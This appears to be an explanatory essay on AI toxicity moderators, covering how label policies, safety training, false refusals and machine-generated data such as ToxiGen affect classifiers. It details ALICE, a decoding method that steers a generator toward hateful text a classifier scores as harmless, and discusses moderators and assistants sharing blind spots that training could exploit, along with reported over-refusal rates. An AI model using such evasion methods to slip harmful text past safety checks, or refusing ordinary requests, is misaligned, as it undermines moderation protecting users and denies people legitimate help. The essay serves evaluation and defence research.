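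The loose mode is much better on ToxicChat and the strict mode is much better on RTP-LX, even though both use the same weights. Much of the difference between moderators' scores may therefore come from what they count as toxic rather than how well they recognise it. This could also explain the Llama Guard models' low scores. The original Llama Guard's rules covered hate but gave no specific guidance on harassment, and later versions may treat ordinary rudeness as acceptable.

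LLaDA-Guard, a more recent moderator described in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), is another generative classifier. It scores a text by how well the model can reconstruct it under each possible label. Its overall F1 was 0.849, a negligible lead over WildGuard at 0.848, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.828. But it did substantially better than both on harmless messages that look harmful. Llama Guard 3 and 4 also rarely flagged such messages, with accuracies of 94.8% and 93.2%, but they missed more of the harmful ones. A moderator can do well on harmful messages by flagging more, or on harmless ones by flagging less, so a newspaper would need to look at both results.

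### Asking the assistant for a label

A developer could also skip the second copy and ask the assistant whether a text is toxic. The scores of GPT-5-thinking and the Qwen labellers suggest that this can work well. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of moderators that handle several kinds of media, two of the top three models were general-purpose models that had not been trained as moderators. The better of the two scored 91.9 overall, and the best dedicated moderator scored 86.0. Larger models generally scored higher, and one general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters scored only 32.3.

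The most direct way to find out how safety training affects labelling is to test the same model before and after that training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) comes close to this by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Granite 3.3 and Mistral as detectors of harmful messages. It reports strong and consistent results for the instruction-tuned models. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* also found that instruction-tuned models recognised toxicity better than their base versions. Neither study isolates the effect of safety training, because general training in following instructions could explain the improvement, and the first study also used different prompts for the two kinds of model.

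In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim asked whether less restricted models might judge hate speech more objectively. They compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones and also told the models to adopt political personas. The safety-trained models had a higher strict accuracy, 69.0% compared with 64.1%, and the personas influenced them less. An earlier version of the study, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025), gave the safety-trained models 78.7%, so most of their original lead disappeared on revision. The study compared finished models, which may differ in more than safety training, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that safety training makes a model a poor judge of hate.

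Safety training can also make an assistant refuse to label comments. *Llama 2* reports that Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a far larger share of 210 harmless requests chosen because they look harmful, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Comments sent for moderation are more like these than like ordinary requests.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how language models wrongly refuse to rewrite hate speech without the hate, a task related to moderation. It cites earlier work in which refusals were a particular problem for text with dialect or culturally sensitive expressions. Models may refuse less often when asked for a one-word label than when asked to rewrite a hateful sentence. A moderation service still has to decide what to do with comments the model refuses to label,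 and if refusals are more common for text about some groups, the missing labels will affect those groups more.

*Optimus* (2025) classifies a text as toxic if Llama 2-Chat refuses to respond to it, so it needs no labelled examples. But Zhao and colleagues found that refusing a request and representing it as harmful are partly separate inside a model, so a refusal is an imperfect sign of what the model has recognised. A classifier like this would also flag the Christmas Crack recipe whenever the assistant refused to give it.

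Models that do answer can flag harmless text as toxic. *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, used language models to check its own examples. These models sometimes labelled a question as toxic because of a single word. For example, the word "illegal" could lead them to flag a question about which methods of stock trading are illegal. The researchers then had a less restricted model answer the doubtful questions, since a heavily safety-trained one would have refused, and judged from the answers whether the questions were really toxic.

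Systems also differ in what they label as hate speech. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a comparison of seven systems on 1.3 million generated sentences. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to label a sentence as hate speech, and OpenAI's moderation service was less consistent. GPT-4o (a general assistant) and Perspective API were the most measured. The systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, interests and class.

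Language models also tend to treat swearing as a sign of hate. They do worse on friendly swearing and on implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without swear words. Implicit hate is particularly hard to collect because searching for offensive words won't find it.

### How a generator taught classifiers about implicit hate

Moderators have relied on generators for examples of implicit hate. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them intended to be toxic and half harmless. About 98% contained no swear words or slurs. Each group had equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements, so a classifier couldn't do well just by treating the group's name as a sign of hate.

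The researchers first collected harmless sentences from news articles and blogs, and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave GPT-3 several examples about one group, either all harmless or all toxic, and it wrote more in the same style. They added the best results to the examples and repeated the process until they had 20 to 50 harmless examples per group. They built up the toxic examples in the same way. This was possible because a base model tends to continue a hateful prompt with more hate, which also makes it a bad chatbot.

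They produced 14,174 of the statements with a further method, ALICE, intended to fool an existing classifier. As GPT-3 writes, ALICE scores each possible continuation using both models:

score = 0.5 × log P(continuation) + 0.5 × log P(chosen label)

The first probability comes from GPT-3 and the second from HateBERT. When the prompt contains toxic examples, the chosen label is "harmless", so ALICE favours sentences that follow naturally from hateful ones but that HateBERT classifies as harmless. For example, if a continuation has a probability of 0.04 and HateBERT gives it a 10% chance of being harmless, the product is 0.004. A continuation with a probability of 0.01 and a 90% chance gets 0.009, so ALICE ranks it higher. When the prompt contained harmless examples, the researchers reversed the label to find harmless sentences that HateBERT would flag. The method resembles GeDi, but it is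 meant to expose a classifier's mistakes.

In a test with 125 prompts, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the sentences GPT-3 wrote with ALICE, compared with 16.8% of those it wrote without it. But ALICE also made the output less toxic, because pushing a sentence towards a "harmless" score sometimes makes the sentence itself harmless. When the prompt was toxic, people judged 67.7% of the sentences written without ALICE to be toxic, compared with 40.3% of those written with it.

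The same figures show that ToxiGen's labels are unreliable, because each statement takes its label from the prompt. About a third of the ordinary statements labelled toxic in that test weren't toxic, though about 95% of those labelled harmless were harmless. The researchers had people check a separate test set of 792 statements. For 90.5% of the machine-written statements, a majority of raters thought a human had written them.

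Despite the errors, training on ToxiGen helped existing classifiers. The table gives their AUC before and after.

| Test | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen, checked by people | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

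The improvement on the first three tests matters most because people wrote those texts, but both classifiers are still far from reliable. The near-perfect scores on ToxiGen itself are probably due partly to GPT-3's style and to patterns in the example sentences. A high ToxiGen score after training on ToxiGen, as in the filtering experiment by Longpre and colleagues, is therefore weaker evidence that a model recognises hate in general.

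Later work on assistants and training data also used ToxiGen. Meta used a HateBERT classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen to estimate how much of Llama 2's data was toxic. That estimate, which informed the model's design, therefore depended on toxic text generated by another language model.

### Toxic examples from models trained not to write them

GPT-3 readily wrote hateful text when given examples. Safety training makes current assistants less likely to do so, which could worsen the training data they generate for moderators, partly because refusals end up in it. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a collection of toxic sentences paired with politer versions written by language models, needed a separate classifier to find and remove refusals.

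The toxic text that models do write may also be repetitive. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) had language models turn harmless sentences into toxic ones, then used these to train other models to remove toxicity. On a combined measure of quality, the model trained on human-written toxic text scored 0.481, and those trained on machine-written text scored up to 0.159 lower. The human data contained 390 different insults. One assistant, Qwen3-32B, used one swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data. The researchers attribute most of the gap in scores to this lack of variety. They tested rewriting, not classification, but a moderator trained on the same text would also see only a narrow range of insults.

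*PersonaHate* (2026) is a counterexample. It used language models to write hate speech in the voices of many invented people, then fine-tuned existing hate speech classifiers on the results. Average F1 rose for four classifiers, from 0.711 to 0.754, 0.714 to 0.742, 0.752 to 0.773, and 0.785 to 0.790. The averages cover five training runs and include tests on both human-written and machine-written text. The weaker classifiers gained most, and some of the gain may come from the machine-written tests. Still, the results suggest that varied instructions can make up for some of the repetitiveness.

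In the same experiment, the score of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, rose from 0.091 to 0.674. It probably started so low because it failed to follow the task, like the original Llama 2 model on ToxicChat, so the increase is weak evidence of what it learned about hate.

*ToxiGAN* (2026) uses a language model only to write neutral text, because safety training may limit how toxic the model's examples can be. A separate generator, trained on toxic data, learns to produce text that differs from the neutral examples by being more toxic. On four datasets, the generator's output was about as toxic as the original training data or more so. The paper suggests that such text can be as useful as real labelled examples when those are scarce.

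Qwen's use of base models is simpler, but it requires access to one. A company that builds its own models can keep an unreleased base model for this purpose. An outside researcher who has access only to the finished assistant would need a suitable open-weight base model. If developers also filtered toxic text from every base model's training data, examples of implicit hate might become harder to produce, both for researchers and for people who want to post them.

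### Starting from two different base models

Developers could remove the conflict by pretraining the assistant on filtered text and the moderator on unfiltered text. The assistant would learn less about abuse from the start, and the moderator would be unaffected. This might appeal most to a company that publishes its assistant's weights but keeps its moderator private.

Pretraining a second base model costs far more than fine-tuning a copy of the first. But the moderator doesn't have to be as large as the assistant. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 0.902 on the English part of RTP-LX in strict mode, close to the 8-billion-parameter version's 0.921. Averaged over all the languages, the gap was wider, at 0.748 and 0.850. The small version also learned from labels written by much larger models, so training it alone would not have been enough.

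A developer can also avoid the expense by running someone else's moderator alongside an assistant made from a base model trained on filtered data. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are both free to use and modify. The moderator's knowledge and rules may not match the assistant's, though gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a new policy without further training.

The filtered assistant is less certain to be better. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, moderate filtering made base models much less toxic, but safety training has a larger effect. The 4chan experiment suggests that a model with some exposure to toxic text may respond better to that training. The filtered assistant might also be worse at handling users who quote abuse or ask for help with it. A teenager who asks whether a classmate's message is a threat needs an assistant that can recognise threats. For most companies that keep their weights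 private, the two-base approach would therefore cost more without a clear benefit.

### When the writer and the judge make the same mistakes

Using one model for both jobs, or two copies of it, creates a different risk. The chance that a toxic reply reaches the user is:

P(toxic reply gets through) = P(assistant writes it) × P(moderator misses it, given that this assistant wrote it)

Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's replies is toxic and the moderator misses 10% of toxic text in general. If the assistant's toxic replies are no harder to spot than other toxic text, one reply in 10,000 will be toxic and get past the moderator. If the moderator misses half of them because it learned the same things from the same data as the assistant, one reply in 2,000 will, which is five times as many. An ordinary test of the moderator wouldn't reveal this, because it measures how often the moderator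 misses toxic text in general.

If the base model's pretraining data contained no examples of a new slur, the moderator may miss it, but the assistant is also unlikely to write it unless a user supplies it. The greater danger is text that the assistant can write fluently but that neither model represents as toxic, such as a polite sentence with contemptuous assumptions. ToxiGen shows that a language model can produce many such sentences.

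Fine-tuning may reduce the overlap, since the moderator learns from labels that the assistant never sees. But those labels may come from the same family of models, as they largely did for Qwen3Guard. *OR-Bench* raises a related concern that using a particular family of models to write the answers would bias its test towards that family.

Qwen also used Qwen3Guard to train an assistant, which could worsen mistakes the two models share. If the moderator overlooks a kind of harmful reply, training on its judgements can teach the assistant to write more of them. The team therefore used two other models to check the results. When the reward depended only on safety, the assistant's replies were almost all safe, but its refusal rate was 96.6%. When the reward also covered helpfulness and discouraged refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%. WildGuard rated 98.1% of these replies as safe, but a large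 Qwen assistant rated only 86.5% as safe.

That gap probably exists because the Qwen judge is stricter, rather than because the assistant learned to exploit weaknesses that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard share. Before this training, the gap between the two judges was even larger (64.7% versus 47.5%). The Qwen judge belongs to the same family as the moderator and the assistant, so in this case a shared family didn't make the judge more lenient.

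Choosing a moderator from another company might help. The seven systems in the Annenberg comparison often disagreed, so one may catch a sentence that another misses. Different base models can still make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar web pages and labelled data. ALICE used only HateBERT's scores to guide its writing, yet Hartvigsen and colleagues found machine-written statements that four other public systems, including Perspective API, also misclassified.

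*PGuard* (2026) distinguishes between moderators that read the assistant's internal activity, as probes do, and separate moderators that read only the text. It compares its own system, which reads internal activity, with separate moderators from the assistant's model family, such as Qwen3Guard, and from other families, such as Llama Guard 4. Researchers could use a similar set of models to measure shared mistakes directly, by collecting toxic replies from several assistants, having people label them, and counting how often each moderator missed replies from its own family and from other families.
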